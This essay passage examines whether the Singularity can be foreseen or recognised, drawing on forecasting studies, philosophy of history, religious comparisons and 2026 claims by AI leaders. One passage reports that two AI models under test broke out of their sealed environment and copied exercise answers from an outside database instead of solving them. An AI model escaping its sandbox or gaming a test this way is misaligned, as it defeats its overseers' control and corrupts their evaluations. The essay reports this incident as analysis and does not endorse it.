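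Kott and Perconti also describe two other studies of long-range forecasts. In 1981, forecasters in Parente and Anderson-Parente's study predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. In 2013, Fye and colleagues found much lower accuracy because they also checked the predicted dates.

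| Study | What the forecasts covered | Time ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | Up to 33 years | Under 50% good and timely |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments in mental health care | 30 years | 72% correct |
| Fye and colleagues | Technological events with a stated year | 1 to 10 years | 38–39% correct |
| Fye and colleagues | Technological events with a stated year | 11 years or more | 14% correct |
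| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20 to 30 years | Average score of 0.76 |

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A 1990 forecast of an event in 2010, for example, was correct if the event happened between 2004 and 2016. The military forecasts had no such test, so a technology that arrived well before 2020 still received full marks. Forecasters therefore seem better at predicting what people will build than when they will build it.

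Kott and Perconti conclude that "the long-term future of technology is not unknowable." Their figures are less impressive than they look, because nobody measured how hard the forecasts were. One of the 81, from a 1996 report, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, but the US Air Force already had one in service by then. Two others, about electromagnetic guns on aircraft, contradicted each other, so a reader in the 1990s could not have believed the whole list. The scientists also scored the forecasts before 2020 arrived.

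Muehlhauser found problems of this kind in every large study of long-range forecasts he examined. Many forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted a central store of data "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities and often had little reason to expect anyone to check their forecasts. He concluded that these studies give little idea of how accurate long-range forecasts can be.

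Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. This is the most serious gap for Popper's argument, because even if all 81 forecasts had been correct, an invention missing from the list could have changed warfare more than everything on it.

Political forecasts give some evidence of how fast foresight fades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons, both of which change slowly. The forecasts looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster on the subjects where expertise had given no advantage even in the short term. The samples were small and the forecasters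 had little time to think, but the result is consistent with foresight fading at different rates for different subjects.

### When twenty years become two

If Popper's argument works, it applies to every period of history. People in 1900 could not foresee everything about 1950, even though no superhuman mind was involved. The argument therefore cannot show that the Singularity is a unique barrier to foresight, but it can show that faster research would reduce how far ahead people can foresee.

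Suppose a city is planning its hospitals, and each year of medical research at today's pace has a 5% chance of producing a discovery that makes the plan useless. The plan has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of lasting twenty years. If that is the lowest chance the planners will accept, they can plan up to twenty years ahead.

Now suppose that research goes ten times as fast. Each calendar year then contains ten years' worth of today's research, so the chance that the plan lasts a year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance that it lasts two years is about 36%, the same as its chance of lasting twenty years at today's pace.

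The planners of a hospital that takes six years to build could once foresee conditions fourteen years past its opening. Now they can foresee only the first two years of construction. A student starting a four-year degree has a similar problem, because she may not be able to foresee which jobs will exist past the middle of her course.

Some forecasts would be affected less than others. If half the risk to the hospital plan came from discoveries that depend on long trials in patients, and those trials went no faster, the total risk would rise 5.5-fold instead of tenfold, and the plan would be good for about three and a half years. Forecasts that hardly depend on new knowledge, such as the dates of eclipses, would last as long as they do now.

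The planners could also get their twenty years back if research returned to its old pace. The risk would return to 5% a year, though they would be planning for a world that the burst of discovery had changed.

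## The idea of a break in history, and its likeness to end-times belief

Many people who expect the Singularity expect something more drastic than faster research. In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil described the Singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Faster research alone would make planning harder, but a city's planners could still use most of what they knew about hospitals.

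A change breaks with the past when what people learned before it no longer helps them understand what comes after. Speed alone is not enough. In 1800 a sailing ship took about five weeks to cross from Liverpool to New York. An aircraft takes about eight hours, roughly a hundredth of the time, but a passenger from 1800 would still understand the purpose of the trip and could compare how long the two crossings take. A break can also happen slowly. Latin turned into French so gradually that parents and children always understood each other, yet after a thousand years a Latin speaker would not have understood the people in a French market.

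Kurzweil's best-known figure is his prediction that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2001. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he described the rupture more cautiously. He wrote that growth rates will stay finite and that the changes will "appear to rupture" history, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves.

### Experience and expectation

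The German historian Reinhart Koselleck used two terms to study how Europeans came to expect a future unlike their past. The *space of experience* is the past that people still carry with them, including what earlier generations taught them. The *horizon of expectation* is what they hope for, fear or predict. He chose the word "horizon" because new experience will open up behind that line, where nobody can see it yet. He illustrated this with a Soviet joke in which Khrushchev announces that communism is already visible on the horizon, and a listener looks the word up and learns that a horizon is an apparent line that retreats as you approach it.

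Two centuries ago, peasants made up as much as 80% of the population in many parts of Europe. They expected to live roughly as their parents had, and new tools spread too slowly to change that expectation. Any hopes beyond this were mostly for the next world. Among educated people, Machiavelli advised anyone who wanted to foretell the future to look to the past, because human affairs always resemble those of earlier times.

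Koselleck argued that people's expectations were then based less and less on their experience. The process began with the new astronomy and the voyages of discovery, and the French Revolution and industry made it part of ordinary life from about 1800. People came to expect a future unlike anything they had experienced, and they called it "progress". They also began using political words such as "socialism" and "communism" for arrangements that hardly anyone had lived under. Koselleck thought that the less experience people had of what such a word described, the more they expected of it.

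The feeling of a break in history is therefore much older than computers. Kurzweil writes that our forebears expected the future to be much like their present, which is true of Koselleck's peasants but not of many educated Europeans since 1800. Alexis de Tocqueville, writing about American democracy in 1840, complained that "the past has ceased to throw its light upon the future". In 1884 the German writer Ludwig Büchner no longer found it astonishing that a century brought nearly as much progress as a thousand years once had. Both were right that a great deal was changing, but much of what people knew about farming, law and one another stayed useful, so a strong sense of living at a break in history is poor evidence that there is one.

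### A change of subject

People who believed in progress could still connect the new future to the past, because they thought of history as a single process in which humanity was the main actor. A Marxist could trace history from ancient slavery through capitalism to a future classless society, and then try to bring that society about.

In *History in Times of Unprecedented Change* (2019), the theorist of history Zoltán Boldizsár Simon argues that Western societies since the Second World War have increasingly expected *unprecedented change*, meaning change that does not develop out of any earlier state of affairs. His main examples are nuclear war, runaway climate change and the Singularity. People imagine each as a point of no return, after which they would lose control over their own condition.

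Ordinary historical change happens to something that lasts. France has had kings, emperors and five republics, and a historian can follow it through all of them. Simon (2018), in *(The Impossibility of) Acting Upon a Story That We Can Believe*, defines unprecedented change as change that replaces the thing that was changing, and applies this idea to Vinge's Singularity. If machines more intelligent than people take over, the future will have a main subject that was absent from earlier history, so no single history can join the two periods. People can still act on such a prospect, but mostly to prevent the worst, whereas believers in progress acted to bring about the best. Simon describes how people now imagine the future and does not assess whether the Singularity will happen.

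Simon's account fits a Singularity in which machines push people aside better than the one Kurzweil expects, in which people merge with their technology until nobody can tell the two apart. Kurzweil's version would be more like Latin turning into French, where the subject of the history changes beyond recognition but isn't replaced. Even if machines did push people aside, a historian could choose a larger subject, as biologists do when they describe how mammals spread after most of the dinosaurs died out. Bostrom does something similar when he defines existential risk as a danger to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which covers both people and their successors.

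In an excerpt from the book, Simon (2020) also concludes that whatever happens after the point of no return is no longer accessible to human reasoning, "given that it no longer entails human mastery". This doesn't follow, since astronomers can't control the planets but predict their motions very well. His own climate example also counts against this conclusion. People may be unable to stop a large ice sheet from collapsing once it has started, but they can calculate that the sea would rise by about seven metres if all the ice on Greenland melted.

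### Extrapolating up to a break

Simon suspects that some technology enthusiasts want both to continue history and to break with it. Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond human limits, often present themselves as heirs of the eighteenth-century Enlightenment and its faith in human improvement. But Simon points out that they want to replace the human condition with something better rather than improve it, and this would end the history of human improvement they claim to continue. Simon (2017), in *Why the Anthropocene Has No History*, finds a "fundamental contradiction" of the same kind in writing about the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which people reshape the whole Earth. Writers treat it as unprecedented and then explain it as the latest stage of a long historical process.

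The case for the Singularity from trends extrapolates from the past to a point where the past stops being a guide. This is consistent, although it looks open to the same complaint. A driver can see from a map that she will reach its edge in twenty miles, though it doesn't show her the road beyond. In the same way, people might use a curve of computing power to estimate roughly when machines will pass some level, even if the curve is useless afterwards.

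The curve cannot establish that anything breaks at that level. If more and more people squeeze into a lift, you can use the trend to predict when their weight will reach a tonne, but you have to know something about the cable to predict whether it will then snap. For the Singularity, the reason to expect a break comes from Good's argument about machines that design better machines. That argument may be wrong, but it isn't an extrapolation, so a forecaster can combine it with a trend without contradiction.

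Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress this century is harder to defend. You get about that total if the rate of progress doubles every decade. The first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, which adds up to 20,460. Only about 460 of those years come before 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. The calculation therefore puts nearly 98% of the century's progress after the rupture, and it assumes the same trend continues throughout. The figure is useful only if the past remains a guide after 2045, which means that progress doesn't break then, at least on that measure. Kurzweil's 2005 wording avoids the problem, because a rupture that only appears to unenhanced people leaves the trend intact. But then he is forecasting very fast change, which some people will experience as a break.

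### Salvation history and apocalyptic AI

Many critics think the idea is an old religious hope or fear in technical language, and that its appeal has little to do with trends.

Karl Löwith, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, gave the general form of this argument decades before Vinge. *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History* (1949) contrasts two ways of thinking about the past. Greek historians expected events to keep following the same pattern of growth and decay. After destroying Carthage, the Roman general Scipio reflected that Rome would one day meet the same end, and the historian Polybius thought few remarks could be more profound. Jews and Christians expected history to move in one direction, towards judgment and salvation. Voltaire and later believers in progress replaced God's will with human reason but still expected a future fulfilment. Löwith concluded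 that modern people who look forward to a better world are in this respect "still Jews and Christians", however little they think of themselves that way.

If Löwith is right, his thesis applies to anyone who thinks history is heading for a better world, including reformers who have never thought about intelligent machines. To say something about the Singularity in particular, a critic needs to show a closer resemblance to end-times belief.

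In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, identifies three elements in early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Believers felt alienated in the existing world, longed for God to set up a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies so that they could live there. Geraci finds all three elements in popular books on robotics and AI. These books express frustration with the limits of the body and hope for a virtual world, which people would enter by copying their minds into machines. Because the copies could be copied again, people would never have to die.

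Some of the wording is also similar. In 1993 Vinge wrote that the old rules might disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and St Paul promised the Corinthians that believers would be changed "in the twinkling of an eye".

More recent critics have also compared fears about superintelligence to end-times belief. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, builds on Geraci's study and places warnings that superintelligence will destroy humanity beside a list of dates predicted for the apocalypse. Religion News Service reports a related charge by the science writer Adam Becker, that people who predict doom from superintelligence serve the same interests as those who predict salvation. This charge does not show that either prediction is wrong, since a prediction can benefit someone and still come true.

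Geraci's three elements fit Moravec and Kurzweil better than they fit some others who expect greater-than-human minds. Good's 1965 paper, for example, describes a very useful machine that he hoped would stay docile, but no heavenly world. The elements are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the future after the Singularity is unpredictable, because someone who accepts that claim has no grounds for expecting either paradise or hell. Believers in the apocalypse could describe the new world because they thought God had revealed it. A writer who calls the future unknowable and also promises immortality is basing that promise on something other than the argument for the Singularity.

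### The warnings from 1998

People who took the Singularity seriously had noticed the likeness long before Geraci's study. In the 1998 debate, Brin placed Vinge's idea in a tradition he called "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state of existence through knowledge and skill. His examples included Marxism, Freud's followers, eugenics, the promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter, and space colonies. He observed that such hopes often come with contempt for contemporary society and a belief in salvation outside it.

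Max More thought the Singularity combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". He took this as a reason to examine the idea more carefully. His objections were practical, such as the time that experiments take and the money a superintelligence would need.

Sandberg was more worried about the idea's effect on discussion. He considered the transcension, in which people become something unknowable, the most dangerous of his three versions of the Singularity because it is the most overwhelming. Broderick quoted his complaint that many conversations stop once someone says that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards. Sandberg thought this ended inquiry in the same way as a believer's "It is the Will of God" and left people feeling helpless. Hanson repeated the comparison when he asked Vinge to stop calling the future unknowable.

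Sandberg's complaint is the most damaging of the three because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A person might conclude by honest argument that the future beyond the Singularity is unpredictable, and still use that conclusion to avoid questions that have answers.

### What a resemblance can prove

The usual reply is that where a belief came from does not settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who showed that a black hole's horizon is not a physical singularity, was a Catholic priest. In 1931 he suggested that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom", and some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported a faint glow of microwaves from every direction, as you would expect if the early universe had been hot and dense. The glow was evidence for a hot beginning whether or not Lemaître's faith had influenced his theory.

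The German philosopher Hans Blumenberg doubted that the modern idea of progress descends from Christian belief about the end of the world. He argued that anyone who calls a modern idea a secular version of a religious one has to show that something passed from one to the other and survived the change, not just that the modern idea came later and looks similar. He collected examples of such claims taken too far, including one that university examinations are a secular Last Judgment. He also thought that progress and the end of the world have different structures, because in Christian belief an event breaks into history from outside, while progress comes from things people are already doing. Koselleck similarly distinguished the Christian expectation that God would shorten the time before the end from the acceleration of modern life, which had causes people could see around them.

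By this test, the Singularity partly resembles the apocalypse. It is supposed to be a great event after which the old rules no longer apply. But its causes are supposed to be ordinary, such as engineers building better computers and companies paying them to do it. No one has to intervene from outside, and the process could fail for ordinary reasons.

Explaining a predicted event by ordinary causes is not enough to make belief in it scientific, though. Marxists also explained the coming of communism by ordinary causes, such as wages and factory ownership, and some kept expecting it regardless of events. The religious comparison is a useful warning about testimony. If people would be confident of paradise whether or not the evidence favoured it, their confidence is not evidence either way. This warning does not apply to arguments that others can check.

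Even people who know about this danger can fall into it. A few paragraphs after his list of failed hopes, Brin wrote that he thought a singularity was very likely, because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." His fear that weapons of mass destruction would spread faster than wisdom is a good reason to want a wiser civilisation, but not a reason to expect one.

In reply to Brin, Vinge said he suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that fitted "some kind of inner needs". He added that any thinker who denies having a bias is at least self-deceiving. When Yudkowsky argued in the same debate that the Singularity was both good and almost inevitable, Vinge felt strongly drawn to agree, but distrusted the feeling. He pointed out that many successful ideologies have combined those two claims, and that the combination persuades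 people "independent of the truth of the underlying claims". Because both claims are sometimes true, he thought people had to watch what actually happened.

### Telling a forecast from a faith

Vinge described how he might turn out to be wrong, which was more useful than admitting bias, since an admission doesn't correct the bias. He asked readers to pretend that it was 2050, that machines had never matched human intelligence, and that they had to explain why their failure had been obvious all along.

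Vinge's own explanation was a law he made up, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each tenfold increase in hardware power therefore improves the software by only the same fixed amount. Thorstad later noted a similar pattern in chess and weather forecasting. In Vinge's imagined world, every attempt at a very large system ends in an expensive failure, and progress stalls although the chips keep improving.

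Vinge then suggested how to tell which outcome was more likely. If programmers went on designing large systems as engineers design bridges, with every step determined in advance, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, he thought the Singularity was more likely, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain, won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that engineers train on data, and testers often have to observe them to find out what they can do.

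This guess could have proved wrong, so it was a forecast. Its success counts against Murphy's Counterpoint, and so removes one reason to think the Singularity impossible. It is much weaker evidence for Vinge's other claims, because networks could have replaced hand-written programs without surpassing people, and people might understand minds that did surpass them.

Another test is how believers respond when a predicted date passes without the event. Koselleck describes how Christians kept expecting the end of the world after repeated prophecies failed. Each failure convinced them that the next prophecy was more likely to be right, and because generations usually passed between disappointments, ordinary experience never weakened the belief.

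A forecaster has to count each year that passes without the predicted event as evidence against it. Suppose she gives the Singularity a 90% chance of arriving within thirty years, spread evenly over them, and a 10% chance of never arriving. After twenty years without it, 30 of her original 90 percentage points remain, against 10 for never, so the chance has fallen to 30 in 40, or 75%. After twenty-seven years it is 9 in 19, a little under half. Rapid improvement in machines could justify more confidence than this, but she would need to point to the improvement. If she still gives 90% after twenty-seven years without any such evidence, she is no longer forecasting, because she has ignored the years in which the Singularity failed to arrive.

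Vinge's 1993 claim can be held to this standard, because he wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. The forecasts of the *AI 2027* team can be too. Its members have moved their dates both later and earlier as evidence came in, whereas the date of a failed end-of-the-world prophecy can only move later.

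## Whether people could tell that it had begun

A forecaster can count the years without the Singularity only if people would recognise it. In 2026 several people building AI announced that the Singularity had arrived or was about to, and others replied that it had not. Hardly anyone on either side had agreed beforehand on what would settle the question.

### The announcements of 2026

The first announcement of the year came from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI. LaPresse (2026) reported on 7 January that he had said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he called a point of no return, similar to an event horizon. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will 'make AGI' after years of wrong AI predictions* (2026) also quotes him as saying "2026 is the year of the Singularity", and notes that in 2024 he had expected artificial general intelligence by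 2025.

By the end of January Musk sounded more cautious. Thousands of people were watching a new social network called Moltbook, where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) posted messages to one another. He called it "Just the very early stages of the singularity". Ma (2026) noted in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that humans may have written some of the most sensational posts.

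In May, at the end of Google's developer conference, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted that people would look back and realise that they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The newsletter writer againstmoloch quotes his whole sentence in *AI Radar #27*.

Sam Altman went further on 25 July, when he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that Altman said in an episode of another podcast, released on 6 December, that people in San Francisco were right "that we are on the eve of the singularity". In eighteen months Altman had placed humanity past the event horizon, then in the Singularity, then just before it. AI had kept improving throughout, so his use of the word must have changed.

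Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, gave the most exact date. They wrote to investors in August that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity" (Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lectured on the subject at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting. He introduced the lecture's text in his newsletter by writing that it was evident "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*).

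Clark followed Vinge in defining the singularity as AI making science advance so fast that people struggle to keep up, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* points out that neither Hassabis nor Altman named a threshold.

### Vinge's signs

Vinge described what to look for, and in 1993 he gave a range of dates, 2005 to 2030, that he still considered reasonable in 2003. By the end of 2026, 22 of those 26 years will have passed.

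One of Vinge's signs was that the idea itself would become "a commonplace". The announcements fit this, but people can also talk a great deal about something that isn't happening. Vinge thought the event might still greatly surprise people who had been talking about it for years.

He expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs", and AI has moved into some demanding work. Kahn reports that OpenAI put 722 AI-written papers online in October, addressing more than 370 open problems in mathematics. According to daily.dev's summary of a lecture Clark gave at Oxford in the spring, Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, and one researcher can direct nine AI agents. That researcher still has a job, but it has become more like a manager's.

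Vinge also expected "true technological unemployment". In 1998 he made the test stricter, requiring unemployment that persists and is "not just job slots moving to new sectors". A hundred call-centre layoffs matched by a hundred new laboratory jobs would not meet that test, even if different people filled the new jobs. Clark described a shift of this kind to the IMF, saying that AI was eliminating jobs in call centres and customer service but adding them in scientific research, according to the Chinese news service 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that some employers have begun to rehire. None of this looks like lasting mass unemployment so far.

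In 1998, Vinge suggested a related sign that has received less attention. If the Singularity was developing, he wrote, the most effective research organisations would not suffer "crippling shortages" of scientists and engineers. A researcher with nine agents has more help than one with none, but companies still compete for particular people. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several top researchers to found a company that would automate research, and that OpenAI recruited a co-founder of a rival laboratory to lead its work on self-improving AI. Companies would have less reason to compete for such people if AI could already do their work.

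Vinge thought that by 1993 ideas were reaching the wider culture in about eighteen months, when they had once taken decades, though he admitted that his imagination might be fading with age. Some opinions about AI now change even faster. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. This is only a weak sign that the Singularity has begun, because social media would spread ideas quickly even if AI had stopped improving ten years ago.

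His guess that large software would come to resemble biology has proved the most accurate, as the success of neural networks shows. He thought people would accept some animal-like unpredictability, even in systems on which lives depend, and gave the film dog Lassie as a precedent. Riemer and Peter (2026), two University of Sydney academics who deny that the Singularity has begun, also describe today's systems in animal terms in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, writing that the machines "sometimes run in directions we forgot to fence off".

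Vinge's last sign was the triggering event itself, which he thought would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers, who might protest that "We were just tweaking some parameters". The closest candidate in 2026 is a breach on 11 July. OpenAI was testing two models on hacking exercises. The models found a way out of their sealed test environment and took the answers from the database of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, instead of solving the exercises.

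The breach surprised OpenAI, but it does not seem to have set off a runaway. Vinge expected the world to be in a new era within a month or two of the trigger, and possibly within a day or two. Nearly five months after the breach, people were still running the AI companies, and Altman was talking about the eve of the Singularity. People watching in July could not have ruled out a runaway based on how startling the breach was, and had to wait to see what followed.

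### The case that it has not begun

Riemer and Peter give a technical reason for their denial. Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and the weights stay the same while people use it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in. They conclude that today's AI lacks the self-improvement that the Singularity requires.

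But Good's loop requires only a machine that can design a better one. A model with fixed weights can write the code for training its successor, make up practice problems and sort the data. The successor may then be more capable even though the first model has not changed.

Riemer and Peter accept that models already do some of this work, but object that people start every round of training. How much this matters depends on what else people do. If AI did all the research and an employee only had to approve each training run with a click, the loop could still run almost as fast as the computers allowed. At present, Axios notes, people also choose the research goals, check the results and manage the huge computing systems that training requires.

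Bostrom has made a more moderate version of the point about weights. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him as seeing the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, but also a lack of continual learning. Working with current AI, he said, is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The lack of continual learning slows self-improvement but does not stop it. If a company trained a new model every three months and included what earlier models had found out, the next training run would begin, on average, about six weeks after a model learned something new.

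Riemer and Peter also deny that machines can "surpass" people, because they see no single scale of intelligence on which to rank both. AI drafts contracts better than almost anyone but fails at some things that any child can do. Hanson and Schneider had similar doubts about a single scale. An intelligence explosion, however, needs machines that are good at AI research, whatever else they can or cannot do, and researchers can measure how good they are at it. The objection is stronger against the idea of a starting date. If machines overtake people at drafting contracts one year and at something else five years later, neither year is obviously the one in which they overtook humanity.

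Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, wanted to see AI set its own goals and keep itself going. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his objection that this "didn't happen at all" in the July breach, when the models were pursuing a task people had given them and OpenAI could still shut them down. But Good hoped his ultraintelligent machine would be docile. A machine that did only what people asked could still outthink them and speed up progress enormously, so Jackson's test is of whether people have lost control of AI.

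Marcus went through several definitions of the Singularity and found that none had been met. People had not merged with computers, for example, and could "still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", though he thought greed was the main reason they didn't. Vinge argued in 1993 that competition would keep people from shutting the technology off even if they could, because whoever gave up an advance in automation would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

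To test AI against Good's definition, Marcus used a list of ten things that an AI as good as the best human experts should be able to do. By his count, AI at the time could do at most two. He wrote soon after Altman's July announcement, before OpenAI's mathematical papers and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But remarkable proofs alone do not meet Good's definition, which covers all intellectual work.

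Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more dismissive. According to The Week, he called talk of the Singularity and of AI becoming conscious speculative and "made up". Neither Good's argument nor a rise in growth depends on AI being conscious, and the fact that someone invented the term is not evidence about whether what it describes will happen.

Tom's Hardware objected that capability per unit of computing should climb steeply in an intelligence explosion, but OpenAI's costs for running its models rose fourfold in 2025 and its profit margin fell. Total costs, however, do not measure the cost of each unit. An airline whose fuel bill has quadrupled may be carrying ten times as many passengers, and so spending less on fuel for each one. The figures do show that OpenAI was paying for growth, which is a practical limit on how fast any self-improvement loop can go.

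### Who directs the research

Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each distinguished greater minds from fast change and from the limits of foresight, and the evidence differs for each of these three ideas. For greater minds, the best single measurement is probably *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each problem among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power, so it would need roughly 100 hours of computing to get as far as the best expert did with 230.

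The result is important because deciding which experiment to run is a large part of directing research. But people chose the eight problems, and a model that excels at them could still be poor at deciding which problems matter.

The study also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, going from 1 to 2.3 takes a little over three and a half months, so if the improvement was smooth, AI matched the best expert attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5. This may have happened between two models, with no event to mark it, and people could learn of it only by testing a later model and working backwards.

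It is harder to measure how much of AI research machines now do. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If so, that progress would fall to about 60% of its present pace without AI. Without people it might soon stop, since nobody would be choosing the goals or checking the results. Vinge's definition requires greater-than-human minds to drive progress. Machines now do much of the work behind AI progress, but people still direct it.

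The people making announcements seem to agree that the last step is still ahead. In the spring, according to daily.dev's summary, Clark predicted that AI would be improving itself recursively by 2028. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes Altman's doubts about what would happen if people "push the button" on full self-improvement, which suggests he thinks nobody has done so yet.

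### Growth too small to see

If the Singularity means runaway growth, it should show up in economic output, and it has not done so yet. In July, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found no decisive evidence of a transformation. American output is now a little over $30 trillion. Clark told the IMF that it could approach $44 trillion by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Warns AI Could Transform US Economy by 2030* (2026), but that figure comes from the most extreme of three cases in a model by Anthropic. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the other two in *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026). The last column of the table shows the average growth each case implies.

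| Case | US output in 2030, in 2025 prices | Compared with no extra effect from AI | Average growth per year from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra effect from AI | $33.5 trillion | – | 2.0% |
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% higher | 2.3% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% higher | 3.6% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% higher | 7.9% |

新智元 reports that growth in the extreme case reaches 15.4% a year by about 2030, fast enough to double the economy in just under five years. That would be astonishing for a rich country, but it is below the 20% a year that Nordhaus chose as the threshold for a Singularity.

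The modest case would be very hard to notice because it adds only about 0.3 percentage points to growth each year. The two estimates of American productivity growth in 2025, 2.7% and 1.9%, differ by more than twice that. People could live in the modest case for several years without being able to tell it from an economy in which AI had no extra effect.

The Collisons saw the change in figures from their company, Stripe. Kahn reports that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, the largest jump ever, and that the typical new business was earning 50% more than new businesses had at the same stage in 2025. An analysis of official data also found 20% more one-person firms since 2025, but little growth in the number of larger ones. These figures cover the part of the economy where AI tools are easiest to adopt, and some of them count firms rather than output. If ten employees leave a company and each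 starts a business doing the same work as before, there are ten new firms and no extra output.

Altman has suggested that output may be the wrong measure. He expects AI to make things so much cheaper that "GDP may go down" while people live far better. Statisticians already allow for falling prices. If a product's price halves and people buy twice as much, spending stays the same, but they record real output as doubling. They are worse at measuring benefits that nobody pays for. A free cure for the common cold would reduce sales of cold remedies, and most of its value would not appear in the figures. If Altman is right, neither high nor low growth would count against his claim, and he would need to name another measure that could.

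### How far ahead people can still see

On the third meaning, the Singularity begins when useful forecasts stop. One check is whether forecasts of AI itself still work. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) notes that this beat the earlier trend, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score within days.

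Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate. If the previous record was on the trend, extending the line would have predicted a score of 174 about four months after that record, and the score came sooner. An error of a few months is a nuisance for product planners, but it's nothing like an opaque wall. Foresight would be failing in Vinge's sense if the errors kept growing until the line was no better than a guess, and one model above the trend isn't enough to show that.

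However, the index predicts test scores, and most people care more about what AI will invent. Altman expects the next models to discover things that were previously impossible to discover, from new chips to perhaps space elevators. He said the order of these discoveries would probably be "very unpredictable", although "the trend seems certain". This is the kind of ignorance that Popper described. Altman found it hard even to guess whether smarter models would do a hundred years' worth of work or a thousand, and he would not make a confident prediction about 2029.

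Forecasts of dates have held up worst, and others besides the *AI 2027* team have revised theirs. According to 80,000 Hours, its host recorded a video on why many experts expected human-level AI later than they had a year before, but their views were already shifting back by the time he published it. Expert opinion on when AI will reach a given level may now be out of date within months, even while the experts agree about the direction.

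In December Altman asked governments to limit how much smarter than people AI can become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". The word "still" implies that people can make such predictions now, so he thinks the Singularity in this sense has not begun, and he hopes to put it off.

### A period with no first day

Several of the people who disagree about whether the Singularity has begun could therefore accept the same facts. Mathematicians may already be in it in Clark's sense, because they expect to spend months or years working through the proofs that OpenAI released in one day. Nobody is in it in Good's sense, as Marcus argues. A patient waiting for a new drug might see little sign of it in any sense. Insilico Medicine used AI to create a drug for a lung disease, but a new trial of the drug, which treated its first patient in September, is to treat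 320 people for 52 weeks.

Even with an agreed definition, people would not be able to recognise the start on the day it happened. On 1 December 2008, the committee of economists that dates American recessions announced that one had begun in December 2007. The committee had accepted measures, such as employment and income, but needed months of figures to distinguish a recession from a brief dip. The start of a lasting acceleration would be hard to recognise for the same reason, and confirming it might take longer because, unlike with recessions, there are no earlier cases to learn from.

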